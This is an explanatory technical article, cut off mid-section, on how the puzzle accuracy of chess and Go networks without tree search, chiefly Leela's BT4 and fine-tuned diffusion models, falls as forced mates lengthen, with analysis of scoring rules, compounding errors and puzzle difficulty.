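# How the accuracy of chess and Go networks without search changes with the length of forced tactical lines

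## What does it mean to test a chess or Go network without search?

The strongest neural chess and Go programs combine a neural network, which gives an immediate judgement of a position, with a tree search, which plays out possible moves and replies before the program chooses a move. Researchers can switch the search off and play whichever move the network rates highest. The network alone is still a strong player. KataGo, an open-source Go program written by David Wu, plays at about the level of a top-100 European professional without search, according to CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), an article about attacks on Go programs.

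Without search, a chess or Go network judges how a game will go without playing out any of the later moves. That makes forced lines a natural test. In a forced line, each of the solver's moves leaves the opponent no reply that avoids the loss, so there is a correct answer and the line has a countable length. The test measures how the network's accuracy changes as these lines get longer.

### What the network outputs and what search adds

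Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes one of its networks. The input holds the current position, the seven positions before it and details such as castling rights. Fifteen layers process the 64 squares in parallel and feed several output heads, including a policy head and a value head. The policy head scores every pair of squares as a move from one to the other. The program then drops the illegal moves and rescales the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. David Wu describes the same two main outputs for KataGo in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. One run of the network from input to output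 is called a forward pass.

Normally a Monte Carlo tree search uses both heads. For each legal move in a position, the search stores the policy probability *P*, the number of visits so far *N*, and the average value *Q* of everything it has evaluated below that move. Each round starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+N}$$

until it reaches a position it has not evaluated yet. Here *T* is the number of visits that all the legal moves in the position have received together. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well. The right-hand term favours moves that have a high policy probability and few visits, and the constant *c* sets the balance. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search passes the value back along the path, flipping its sign at every ply (a ply is one move by one side). When the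 budget runs out, the engine plays the most visited move.

Search can therefore correct a bad first guess from the policy head if it has enough rounds to find the refutation. It also applies the rules of the game and, as Sandmann and colleagues note, scores checkmates and stalemates exactly without using the network. A network without search has to predict even a mate in one from its weights alone.

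The search also supplies the policy head's training target. In self-play games the program records what share of the visits each move received at the root of the tree. Training pushes the policy head towards those shares and the value head towards the final result. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the loss for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. Apart from a penalty on large weights it is

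$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

where *z* is the result of the game, *v* the predicted result, *π* the visit shares and *p* the policy probabilities. The policy head is therefore a one-pass imitation of a much longer computation. The Leela games that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, used as training data came from searches of 600 nodes per move. Nothing in this objective singles out puzzles.

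### "Searchless" can mean two different players

A raw network, in the strict sense, runs once per position and plays the move its policy head ranks highest. Leela does this when its search is limited to one node.

The word "searchless" covers more than that. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search. Their main player runs the network on the current position once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. They also built a version that makes each legal move, evaluates the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent in the worst position. Neither player builds a tree, but the second looks one ply ahead, and scoring every candidate move is much the same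 thing. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, class the main player as a "one-ply value lookup", and they list a further group of "searchless" systems that use a fixed, shallow decoding procedure instead of a tree.

Scores depend heavily on whether the network chooses moves with its policy head or its value head. On the 10,000 chess puzzles of Ruoss and colleagues, a Leela network solved 88.6% when it played from its policy head and 95.9% when it played from its value head. For AlphaZero the figures were 56.1% and 82.0%. Monroe and colleagues found a smaller gap in their stronger 191-million-parameter network, which solved 93.5% with the policy head and 97.2% with the value head. Playing from the value head took about twenty times the computation, since a typical position has at least twenty legal moves to evaluate. Some of the gap presumably exists because the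 value head judges positions in which the key move has already been played. We can therefore infer little about a single forward pass from a "searchless" engine's result without knowing which head chose the move.

### One puzzle, counted in plies and in moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests Leela's policy network alone on a short example. White is to move, and the only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving the rook to h4.

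A chess player calls this a mate in two because White makes two moves. The line has three plies, which are a knight move, a pawn move and a rook move. A mate in *N* takes 2*N* − 1 plies, so a mate in five takes nine. The solver makes *N* decisions, and a raw network makes each one in a separate forward pass on a new position. When the network has to choose the rook move, it only has to find a mate in one. Nearly all of the difficulty is in choosing the knight move, which loses a piece unless the rook move follows.

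Papers define "move" differently. Jenner and colleagues use it for a ply, so their "3rd move" is the rook to h4, which chess books would call White's second move. Papers that sort puzzles into mates in one, two, three or more count only the solver's moves. Comparing "three moves ahead" in one paper with "mate in three" in another can therefore mean comparing three plies with five.

A correct knight move does not by itself show that the network took the rook move into account. A commenter on Jenner's post about the paper points out that the sacrifice belongs to a familiar pattern in which the king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can move to the h-file. A network could learn only that knight to g6 tends to be good in such positions. Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of look-ahead inside the network, which is a different kind of evidence from a puzzle score.

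### Forced lines in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Under the computer rules that CHAI describes, a player's score counts their stones and the empty regions that border only their colour, and White gets some extra points because Black starts.

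An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. The opponent can play inside a one-point eye only if the new stone fills the group's last liberty and so captures it. Otherwise the stone would have no liberties. A group with two separate eyes is safe, or "alive", because the attacker would have to fill both at the same time. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape some other way, such as by capturing its attackers first, is "dead" even while its stones are still on the board. A life-and-death problem asks whether a group can be killed or saved, and how.

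In a Go ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty and the defender extends to get a second, so the stones zigzag across the board. The group dies if the chase reaches the edge, but it can usually escape if it runs into another of the defender's stones and connects to it. The number of plies measures something different in a ladder than in a life-and-death problem, because a ladder can run for dozens of plies with almost no choice at any step, while a life-and-death problem may be over in five and branch at each of them.

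### Puzzles and their ratings

Most of the chess evidence comes from Lichess, a free playing site with a public database of puzzles taken from real games. Each puzzle has a starting position with one clearly best move and a recorded main line for both sides. Many of the lines stop at a decisive gain of material. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes image-generating models trained to draw the next move onto a picture of the board. Of the 10,000 puzzles in its test set, 7,800 do not end in mate.

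Every puzzle also has a rating, on the same kind of scale as a player's. Lichess computes it with the Glicko-2 system from how often people solve the puzzle. In the set used by Ruoss and colleagues, ratings run from 399 to 2867. Miłosz and colleagues stress that these ratings order puzzles by how hard humans find them. Length is only one of the things that can make a puzzle hard for people, so plotting accuracy against rating doesn't show how accuracy changes with length.

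### Three measures of depth

The simplest measure is the number of moves in the solution. It suits mates, because the line ends when the game does. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses it to test a Leela network on 20,000 positions for each length from mate in one to mate in four, and on 5,000 for mate in five. Miłosz and colleagues found that the Lichess category for mate in five also contains longer mates, so they kept only the 4,465 puzzles where the mate takes exactly five moves. For puzzles without a mate, the measure is less precise, because the recorded line ends well before the game does.

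Required search depth is instead measured with an engine. Razlighi and colleagues define it as the shallowest depth, up to 30, at which Stockfish prefers the puzzle's answer. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses a similar measure, the depth at which Stockfish first picks the move it chooses after its longest search. Neither number is a direct count of plies. Stockfish found the answer at depth 1 in 7,748 of Razlighi and colleagues' puzzles, but they warn against reading this as "one move ahead". At depth 1 the engine still follows captures until the position is quiet, then scores it with a network trained on deeper searches. A crude rule that plays a mate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check, finds only 42.3% of those answers.

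The cleanest measure is the exact distance to the win, which is known only where someone has solved the game or part of it. For endgames with very few pieces, a program can work backwards from every checkmate and label each position with the number of moves that perfect play needs. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) does this for king and rook against king, where no win takes more than 16 moves. Razlighi and colleagues use an exact solver for Connect Four to group positions by the number of moves to a forced win. This measure covers only a narrow range of positions, and driving a lone king to the edge with a king and rook has little in common with a tactic such as a knight sacrifice on g6.

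### First move or whole line

First-move accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the network finds the first move of the solution. Whole-line accuracy is the share in which it finds every move the solver has to make, which Lichess also requires before it counts a puzzle as solved by a person. The two can differ a lot for the same model. One of the image models from Razlighi and colleagues finds the first move in 62.5% of puzzles and the whole line in 38.3%.

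Whole-line scoring varies in strictness. Ruoss and colleagues require an exact match with the recorded solution. Sandmann and colleagues also accept a different line if it ends in checkmate. On mate puzzles, Miłosz and colleagues accept any move that keeps a forced mate. The choice probably matters little, at least on ordinary puzzles. When Razlighi and colleagues gave credit for equally good alternatives, their score rose only from 38.3% to 38.8%.

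All of these rules test the network against only one defence, the reply in the database, which is less demanding than requiring it to force the win against any defence. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* reports that, in the king-and-rook endgame, a network with hand-derived weights mates from 61.79% of positions against one particular defender, but from only 8.66% when the test covers every possible defence.

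Accuracy also doesn't measure how close a network came to solving a puzzle. Miłosz and colleagues therefore compute a solution probability, the product of the probabilities that the policy head gives to the winning moves along the line. Suppose a network gives 60% to the knight move in the puzzle above and 95% to the rook move that follows. Both are its top choices, so the puzzle counts as fully solved, and the solution probability is 57%. If the knight move had 40% and a quiet move had 45%, the puzzle would count as a complete failure under either scoring rule, but the solution probability would still be 38%.

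## How fast does accuracy fall as forced mates get longer?

Two groups have measured how accuracy without tree search changes with the length of a forced mate. Both used the same released weights of BT4, a 15-layer Leela model that matches the 191-million-parameter network Monroe and colleagues tested. Even without search, BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

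BT4 finds almost every mate in one. Its accuracy falls slowly at first, to about 90% for mates in three, and then faster. The two groups' results differ widely at mate in five, with 70.7% and 58.0%. The table also includes two image-generating models from Razlighi and colleagues, which work quite differently from Leela. The number of puzzles is in brackets.

| | BT4, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* | BT4, Miłosz and colleagues | Video model, Razlighi and colleagues | Image model, Razlighi and colleagues |
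|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Not stated | Every solver move; any move that keeps a forced mate counts | First move only; must match the recorded answer | First move only; must match the recorded answer |
| Mate in one | 99.6% (20,000) | 99.94 ± 0.04% (20,000) | 92.4% (853) | 90.4% (853) |
| Mate in two | 97.0% (20,000) | 98.82 ± 0.15% (20,000) | 87.2% (944) | 85.3% (944) |
| Mate in three | 89.0% (20,000) | 92.58 ± 0.36% (20,000) | 76.7% (313) | 69.6% (313) |
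| Mate in four | 77.6% (20,000) | 77.16 ± 0.58% (20,000) | 64.4% (90, four or more) | 64.4% (90, four or more) |
| Mate in five | 70.7% (5,000) | 58.01 ± 1.45% (4,465, exactly five) | – | – |
| No mate | – | – | 57.5% (7,800) | 56.4% (7,800) |

The ± figures are 95% intervals. They cover only the luck of which puzzles ended up in the sample.

The samples shrink towards the bottom of the table because long mates are rare. *Puzzle Themes*, Lichess' list of puzzle categories, lists 912,293 mates in one and 825,000 mates in two, but only 29,487 mates in four and 6,387 mates in five or more.

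### Does the fall speed up?

In Miłosz and colleagues' results, accuracy falls by 1.1 percentage points between mate in one and mate in two, then by 6.2, 15.4 and 19.2 points as the mate lengthens to three, four and five moves. These growing drops could suggest that the network handles mates well up to some length and then starts to fail.

Percentage points are a poor guide here, though, because a score close to 100% has almost no room to move. The puzzles could get much harder between mate in one and mate in two and the score would barely change. Odds don't have this problem. BT4 solves roughly 1,700 mates in one for each one it misses. For mates in two the ratio is 84 to 1, for mates in three 12 to 1, for mates in four 3.4 to 1, and for mates in five 1.4 to 1. Each extra move therefore divides the odds by about 20, then 7, then 3.7, then 2.4. On this scale the biggest loss comes at the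 very start and each further move costs less. (The factor of 20 is rough, since it rests on about a dozen missed mates in one.)

Neither scale is the correct one, but the odds don't collapse at any point between one and five moves, which they should if BT4 had a hard limit in that range.

BT4 misses a few mates in one, so some feature of the position other than the length of the line can determine whether the network finds a mate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines a position in which White can mate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. When the researchers removed White's pawn from g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%.

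### Two figures for mate in five

With samples this large, luck in the choice of puzzles would rarely shift the difference by more than about two points, so it can't explain a gap of almost 13.

The two groups ran their tests differently. Miłosz and colleagues applied the scoring rule in the table, kept only mates in exactly five, and gave the network the real moves that led up to each position. Oddly, most of these choices should have raised their score. Removing the longer mates makes the set easier, if anything, and accepting alternative mating moves can only help. The real move history probably helps too, since it is part of the network's normal input. Only the demand for a complete line lowers the score.

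*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* doesn't say whether its accuracies refer to the first move or the whole line, and it doesn't mention move history. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the accuracies count only the first move. This is an inference, but some arithmetic supports it.

The whole Lichess database has only 4,465 mates in exactly five, so a sample of 5,000 almost certainly contains some longer ones. Lichess lists 6,387 puzzles as mates in five or more, which suggests that about 30% of the sample would be longer than five moves, though this share is approximate because the database changes over time. If both groups scored whole lines, and BT4 solved 58.0% of the exact fives in both samples, then even solving every longer mate would have given it an overall score of 70.6%, slightly below the reported 70.7%. A network that fails on four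 in ten mates in five would not solve every mate in six or seven.

The results for shorter mates support the same explanation. Both groups used the same positions up to mate in four, so any gap there should come from how they ran the test. The earlier scores are lower than those from Miłosz and colleagues by 0.3 points for mates in one, 1.8 for mates in two and 3.6 for mates in three, but 0.4 points higher for mates in four. A stricter matching rule or a missing move history could explain the lower scores, but it's hard to see how either could explain the higher one. First-move scoring could, because it makes no difference for a mate in one and becomes more lenient as the line gets longer.

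A stricter matching rule could explain the small gap at mate in one. A test that accepts only the recorded answer would mark some correct mates as wrong, and doing so on just 0.3% of puzzles would produce the gap. In six of the 853 mates in one that Razlighi and colleagues used, Stockfish chose a different, equally good mate at every search depth.

If this reading is right, 70.7% is first-move accuracy on mates in five or more and 58.0% is whole-line accuracy on mates in exactly five, so the two figures are compatible. It would also help explain why the curves end differently. The earlier scores fall by 11.4 points from mate in three to mate in four and by only 6.9 from four to five, while the scores from Miłosz and colleagues keep falling faster. Part of that steeper ending would come from having to get more moves right in a row.

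### Networks that draw the move

BT4 is one network with one kind of training, so we can't tell from its results whether the fall in accuracy is peculiar to Leela. Razlighi and colleagues tested two general-purpose generators that have very little in common with BT4. They fine-tuned the image editor Qwen-Image-2.1 and the video generator Wan2.2 to draw chess moves.

The image model receives a 256 by 256 pixel picture of the board and a fixed instruction that names the side to move. It returns the same picture with the starting square of its move tinted blue and the destination tinted red. A simple program compares the two pictures, finds the strongest blue and red marks, and converts them to a move. The model receives neither the rules of chess nor a list of pieces, and an illegal move counts as a miss.

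The video model receives the same picture as its first frame. It generates a clip that alternates between a board with a marked move and the board after that move, for up to eight plies, including the opponent's replies. The scores in the table are based only on the clip's first move.

Both are diffusion models, which learn to recover pictures from noisy versions of them. To produce a picture, such a model normally starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps, here 20 for the image model and 30 for the video model. Razlighi and colleagues got better chess moves by stopping after one. At full noise the input contains no hint of the answer apart from the board itself, so the best possible output is an average of all the candidate pictures:

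$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_m \pi(m)\, I_m$$

Here *I*ₘ is the board with move *m* marked on it, and *π*(*m*) is the probability the model gives that move. The result is a board with several faint, overlapping marks, and the strongest usually belong to the most probable move. Running all the steps instead turns the noise into one clean move, which amounts to sampling a move from these probabilities.

Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each probability matches the chance that the move is right. Choosing the move with the strongest mark is then right 50% of the time, while drawing a move at random from these probabilities is right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). In practice, the one-step method raised first-move accuracy across the 10,000 test puzzles from 56.0% to 62.5% for the image model and from 56.4% to 63.9% for the video model.

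The mate scores in the table come from the one-step method. Like BT4, this method chooses a move from a single run of a network with no tree search, so the comparison between them is fairer than it may seem.

The two kinds of network differ most in their training. The diffusion models learned chess from three million Lichess puzzles instead of self-play games, with the recorded solution as the target. Razlighi and colleagues let no game supply both training and test puzzles, and they removed every training puzzle whose starting position also appeared in the test set.

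One of the test puzzles is a mate in three. White can win an undefended rook immediately, but both models instead move the queen to f7 with check, which forces the black king into the corner. White then sacrifices the queen on f8, a black rook takes it, and a white rook recaptures with mate. The image model found the three white moves one at a time, each from a new picture of the board.

### The diffusion models' curve

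The diffusion models are much less accurate than BT4 even on mates in one. They miss between one in ten and one in thirteen, while BT4 misses about one in 1,700 by Miłosz and colleagues' count. Between mates in one and mates in four or more, accuracy falls by 28 percentage points for the video model and 26 for the image model. BT4's accuracy falls by 23 points between mate in one and mate in four. So the fall is not limited to Leela's design or its training on self-play.

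The video model and BT4 lose a similar number of percentage points, but the video model's odds of success fall far less, from 12 to 1 for mates in one to 1.8 to 1 for the longest group. Some of that difference must come from the scoring, since the diffusion models only had to find the first move.

The end of this curve is also much less certain than the end of BT4's. Only 90 puzzles are mates in four or more, and each model solved 58 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 74%. The image model's drop from mates in three (69.6% to 64.4%) could easily be due to chance. The video model's larger drop (76.7% to 64.4%) is only slightly larger than chance would plausibly produce. We can't tell from these data whether the curve flattens after mate in three.

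Accuracy may also fall partly because long mates were rarer in training. If the three million training puzzles had the same mix as the categories that Lichess lists, the training set included about 430,000 mates in one and only about 17,000 mates in four or more. The table doesn't show how much of the fall is due to rarity and how much to length.

The bottom row shows that length isn't the only factor, since a puzzle without mate can be harder for these models than a longer one with mate. On puzzles that don't end in mate, the models find the first move 57.5% and 56.4% of the time, clearly less often than for mates in three, even though many of these puzzles require only two solver moves. Very few require just one, because mates in one account for nearly all of the 959,551 one-move puzzles on Lichess. Razlighi and colleagues point out that even the longest mates score higher than the puzzles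 without mate, but with 90 puzzles that gap could be due to chance. The gap for mates in three is reliable. Perhaps mating attacks are easier to spot because they so often begin with a check.

### How far above chance are the longest mates?

Choosing a legal move at random gives the right first move in 5.5% of Razlighi and colleagues' test puzzles. Their models' accuracy on mates in four or more is 64.4%, about twelve times as high.

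BT4 outperformed guessing by an even wider margin, because it had to find the whole line. A random player with a 5.5% chance at every move would get five in a row about once in two million attempts. The true figure depends on how many legal and winning moves each position offers, but a rough estimate is enough for this comparison. BT4 solved about 2,590 of the 4,465 mates in five, or 58%. That is a large drop from 99.9%, but still far better than guessing.

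A model could easily beat chance by remembering similar positions, so Razlighi and colleagues also tested how accurate copying would be. For each test puzzle, they found the most similar position in the training data and played the move recorded there. This was right 18.6% of the time. Playing the most common move among the 16 most similar positions was right 27.0% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the video model. On puzzles where at least 13 of the 64 squares differed from the nearest training position, accuracy was 8.7% for copying the nearest move and 59.1% for the video model.

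Razlighi and colleagues then removed or shifted a single piece in the test positions and used Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. The video model kept its original move 95.8% of the time when the best move was unchanged. When the best move changed, the model kept the old move 37.0% of the time and found the new best move 45.5% of the time. A baseline that copied the nearest training position kept its move at similar rates in the two cases (36.2% and 32.1%). Memory for similar boards therefore can't account for most of the model's success on puzzles in general. The tests were not broken down by mate length, however, so the longest mates the model solved may have been unusually similar to positions in its training data.

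## How much of the fall comes from having to find several moves in a row?

A mate in five gives the network five chances to go wrong. When a test requires the whole line, accuracy will fall with length even if every move is equally easy to find. Some of BT4's drop from 99.94% on mates in one to 58.01% on mates in five must come from this effect.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on language models that carry out long tasks, sets out the simplest version of the argument. Suppose a model gets every step right with the same probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. It then gets *N* steps right with probability

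$$p^N$$

BT4 finds both moves in 98.82% of mates in two, which implies a success rate of 99.4% per move. At that rate it would solve about 97% of mates in five, and its accuracy would fall to 58% only when lines were about 92 moves long. Compounding at a constant rate therefore explains about 3 of the 42 percentage points that BT4 loses, so the individual moves must also get harder as the mates get longer.

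### How hard is each move?

The accuracies that Miłosz and colleagues measured allow two simple estimates of this. The last three columns of the table are calculations from their figures, not results they report.

| | Measured whole-line accuracy | Prediction at 99.4% per move | Average rate per move | Estimated first-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
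| Mate in two | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Mate in three | 92.6% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 93.7% |
| Mate in four | 77.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 83.3% |
| Mate in five | 58.0% | 97.1% | 89.7% | 75.2% |

The average rate per move is the *N*-th root of whole-line accuracy. It treats all the moves in a line as equally hard, but the last move is always a mate in one, which BT4 almost never misses.

The first-move rate allows for this. Once the solver has found the first move of a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If that position is like an ordinary mate-in-four puzzle, then

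$$W_5 = F_5 \times W_4$$

where *W* is whole-line accuracy and *F* is first-move accuracy. Dividing 58.01 by 77.16 gives a first-move rate of 75.2%. On this estimate, BT4 misses the first move in about 25% of mates in five, and in another 17% it starts correctly and goes wrong later.

The assumption is probably a little off. A mate in five whose first move BT4 finds is probably one of the easier ones, so BT4 should finish it more often than it solves an ordinary mate in four. That would put the true first-move rate below 75.2%, though it can't be below the whole-line figure of 58.0%. The true rate could instead be above 75.2% if the later positions in long mates are harder than ordinary shorter puzzles.

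The other set of BT4 results offers a rough check on the last column. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* probably scored only first moves. If so, its 77.6% for mates in four and 70.7% for mates in five directly measure what that column estimates, and they are five or six points lower than the estimates. Some of that gap could come from the easier-puzzle effect, and some from the longer mates in the sample and other differences between the tests. If the scores are for whole lines, the constant-rate explanation still fails, because the result for mates in two would then predict about 93% for mates in five, well above 70.7%.

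### The probability of the whole solution

Unlike whole-line accuracy, solution probability drops when the right move only narrowly comes out on top. Where several moves win at the same turn, Miłosz and colleagues add up their probabilities before multiplying along the line:

$$p^* = \prod_{t=1}^{N}\ \sum_{a \in W_t} \pi(a)$$

where *W*ₜ is the set of winning moves at the solver's *t*-th turn and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the policy head gives to move *a*. Usually only one move wins. If you picked every solver move at random according to these probabilities, *p*\* would be your chance of playing a winning line against the recorded defence.

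The geometric mean of BT4's solution probability is 0.915 for mates in one, 0.819 for mates in two, 0.615 for mates in three, 0.344 for mates in four and 0.161 for mates in five. It falls by a factor of almost six over this range, while whole-line accuracy falls by less than half.

Much of the difference comes from correct moves that BT4 ranks first but gives a probability well below 100%. In one rook-and-knight endgame, a rook move to h6 is the only mate among 24 legal moves. BT4 gives it 68.7%, and gives 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate. If BT4 gave 68.7% to each of five winning moves in a puzzle, it would still solve the puzzle, but the solution probability would be 15%.

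The type of average matters too. A geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes the root, so a few near-zero probabilities can lower it sharply. In an example from Miłosz and colleagues, three puzzles with solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.899 and 0.001 have an ordinary mean of 0.600 but a geometric mean of 0.093. Both effects appear in their set of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. BT4 solves 60.0% of these, but its solution probability has an ordinary mean of 0.302 and a geometric mean of 0.199.

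Because the logarithms of the probabilities add up along a line, the *N*-th root of the geometric mean solution probability is exactly the geometric mean of the probability BT4 gives to the winning moves at each turn, whether or not BT4's errors are independent. This per-move figure falls from 91.5% for mates in one to 69.4% for mates in five. If it had stayed at 91.5%, the solution probability for mates in five would have been 0.64. So having to find five moves instead of one lowers the solution probability by a factor of 1.4, and the greater difficulty of the moves lowers it by a further factor of 4.

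Dividing the accuracy at each length by the accuracy at the next shorter length again gives a rough accuracy for the first move alone, about 90% for mates in two and 47% for mates in five. This avoids one weakness of the earlier estimate because it includes the later moves of every puzzle, not only the puzzles that BT4 started correctly. It still assumes that the rest of a long mate is like an ordinary shorter mate.

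A network with a lower solution probability doesn't necessarily miss more wins. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of BT4 with a bonus for spreading its probability over many moves. It solved 81.6% of mates in four, compared with 77.2% for the original, even though its solution probability for them was only 0.037, compared with the original's 0.344.

### First moves and whole lines in the diffusion models

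First-move accuracy has to be estimated for BT4, but Razlighi and colleagues measured it directly for their image and video models, along with whole-line accuracy. They gave the model the starting position and then, for each later move, the true board after the recorded reply, even if the model's previous move had been wrong. A model that makes an early mistake therefore fails the puzzle, but the mistake doesn't make the later positions harder.

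The table shows the video model's results with the one-step method on puzzles of all kinds, not only mates. The first-move figure for two-move puzzles and the last column were calculated from the published results.

| Solver moves in the solution | First move correct | Whole line correct | Rest correct, if the first move was |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92.2% | 92.2% | – |
| Two | about 65% | 49.4% | about 76% |
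| Three | 57.4% | 25.8% | 45% |
| Four or more | 57.1% | 12.3% | 22% |

When lines lengthen from three solver moves to four or more, first-move accuracy barely changes, but whole-line accuracy halves. The samples are too small to reliably detect a change of about three points in first-move accuracy, but a change of that size would be far too small to explain the halving. Nearly all of the drop in whole-line accuracy must come from the moves after the first.

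Most of the halving seems to come from the number of later moves rather than their difficulty. In three-move puzzles that the video model starts correctly, it finds both remaining moves 45% of the time, or about 67% per move. The totals in the paper imply that puzzles in the longest group have about three and a half later moves on average. If the model found each of those moves 67% of the time, it would solve about 14% of these puzzles, close to the measured 12.3%.

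The image model shows the same pattern. It solves 90.2% of one-move puzzles, 47.0% of two-move puzzles, 23.6% of three-move puzzles and 11.4% of longer ones. Across the whole test set it finds 62.5% of first moves and 62.8% of later moves, although its training included only first positions. Without the one-move puzzles, which are nearly all easy mates in one, its first-move accuracy is about 60%, so later moves in these puzzles are only slightly easier than the first. Forced mates differ because each correct move leaves a shorter mate to find, and BT4 is much better at shorter mates.

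### Errors cluster within puzzles

All the calculations that multiply success rates assume that the steps are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studies errors in language models' long tasks, warns that *p*ᴺ is only a baseline, because dependence between steps can make the true success rate much higher or lower.

In chess puzzles, dependence between errors raises the solve rate. Suppose a network faces equal numbers of two kinds of two-move puzzle, and finds each move 90% of the time in the easy kind and 30% of the time in the hard kind. Its average accuracy per move is 60%, so if its errors were independent it would solve 36% of the puzzles. It would actually solve 81% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall, because its errors are concentrated in hard puzzles that it would probably have failed anyway.

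Razlighi and colleagues found this effect in the image model. It solves 38.3% of whole puzzles, compared with the 33.1% expected if its success on each move were independent of the others. They conclude that difficulty tends to persist from one move of a puzzle to the next.

BT4's errors cluster too. In a set of 100,000 puzzles of all kinds, Miłosz and colleagues counted 6,840 wrong moves at 231,739 positions where the solver had to move. If those errors had been spread at random, BT4 would have failed about 6.7% of the puzzles. It failed 6.15%, so some puzzles contained more than one error. Clustering has a small effect on the overall score because BT4 makes few mistakes.

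Clustering also means that the average rates per move in the first table are probably too high. They were calculated as if errors were independent, but a network whose errors cluster can make more wrong moves and still get the same share of whole lines right. BT4's true accuracy per position on mates in five is therefore probably a little below 89.7%.

Small tests make it harder to detect whether errors cluster in the same puzzles. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested KinGPT, a small language model trained only on chess positions and their best moves, on 100 puzzles each of mate in one, two and three. Its best version found the right move in 84.6% of positions and solved 74.5% of whole puzzles. If every move had an independent 84.6% chance of being right, it would have solved about 72%. With only 300 puzzles, the difference could easily be due to chance. The whole-puzzle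 score would also be higher than this prediction if KinGPT is more accurate on mate-in-one puzzles, because they make up a third of the puzzles but only a sixth of the positions.

### How much does compounding explain?

BT4's accuracy falls by 42 points between mates in one and mates in five. About 17 of those points come from failures after a correct first move. The other 25 come from the first move itself, so BT4 would lose them even if only the first move were scored. Adding moves as easy as those in a mate in two would lower its accuracy by only about 3 points, but the later moves of a mate in five are harder because the second move is the start of a mate in four.

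Having to find several moves in a row matters more for the video model. Its whole-line accuracy is 80 points lower on puzzles with four or more moves than on one-move puzzles. Lower first-move accuracy accounts for 35 of those points, and failures after a correct first move account for the other 45.

These shares aren't strictly comparable, because BT4's figures cover only mates and the video model's cover all puzzles. But the difference in accuracy per move explains much of the contrast. With each extra move, a network that finds 99.4% of moves loses about 0.6% of its remaining successes, while one that finds 67% loses about a third.

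## Is it the length of the line or the general difficulty of the position that matters?

Long forced lines tend to be rarer than short ones, they contain more sacrifices, and people find them harder. In the test set of Razlighi and colleagues, Stockfish prefers the right first move only at depth 6 or more in 462 of the 10,000 puzzles. Lichess tags 30% of these deep puzzles as sacrifices, compared with 10% of the whole set. Their mean rating is 2232, compared with 1649 for the other puzzles. If a network does badly on deep puzzles, any of these properties could be the cause.

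Rarity is the easiest explanation to check. The video model finds the first move in 92% of puzzles with one solver move and about 65% of those with two, although Lichess lists only 959,551 one-move puzzles and 3,250,095 two-move puzzles. If rarity drove the results, a model trained on these puzzles should do better on the two-move ones. Rarity doesn't explain the results for longer puzzles either. The model's first-move accuracy is about 57% both for three-move puzzles and for longer ones, even though the database has 1,628,768 three-move puzzles and less than a third as many longer ones (512,254). This check doesn't work for mates, because the number of mate puzzles falls steadily as the length grows.

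The video model finds the first move less often in sacrifice puzzles (55.6%) than in all puzzles (63.9%). But obvious moves are also right less often in these positions. The crude rule that looks only for a mate, a capture or a check drops from 38.0% to 26.8%. Among the 462 deep puzzles, the model does as well on the sacrifices (42.4%) as on the whole group (42.2%), so the large share of sacrifices can't be why it does worse on deep puzzles.

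### Ratings measure what people find hard

Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle, as Lichess' *new puzzles are here* explains. A person who finds the solution wins the game and takes rating points from the puzzle. Otherwise the puzzle wins. In the simpler Elo system, which works in a similar way, a person's expected chance of solving a puzzle is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{puzzle}}-R_{\text{person}})/400}}$$

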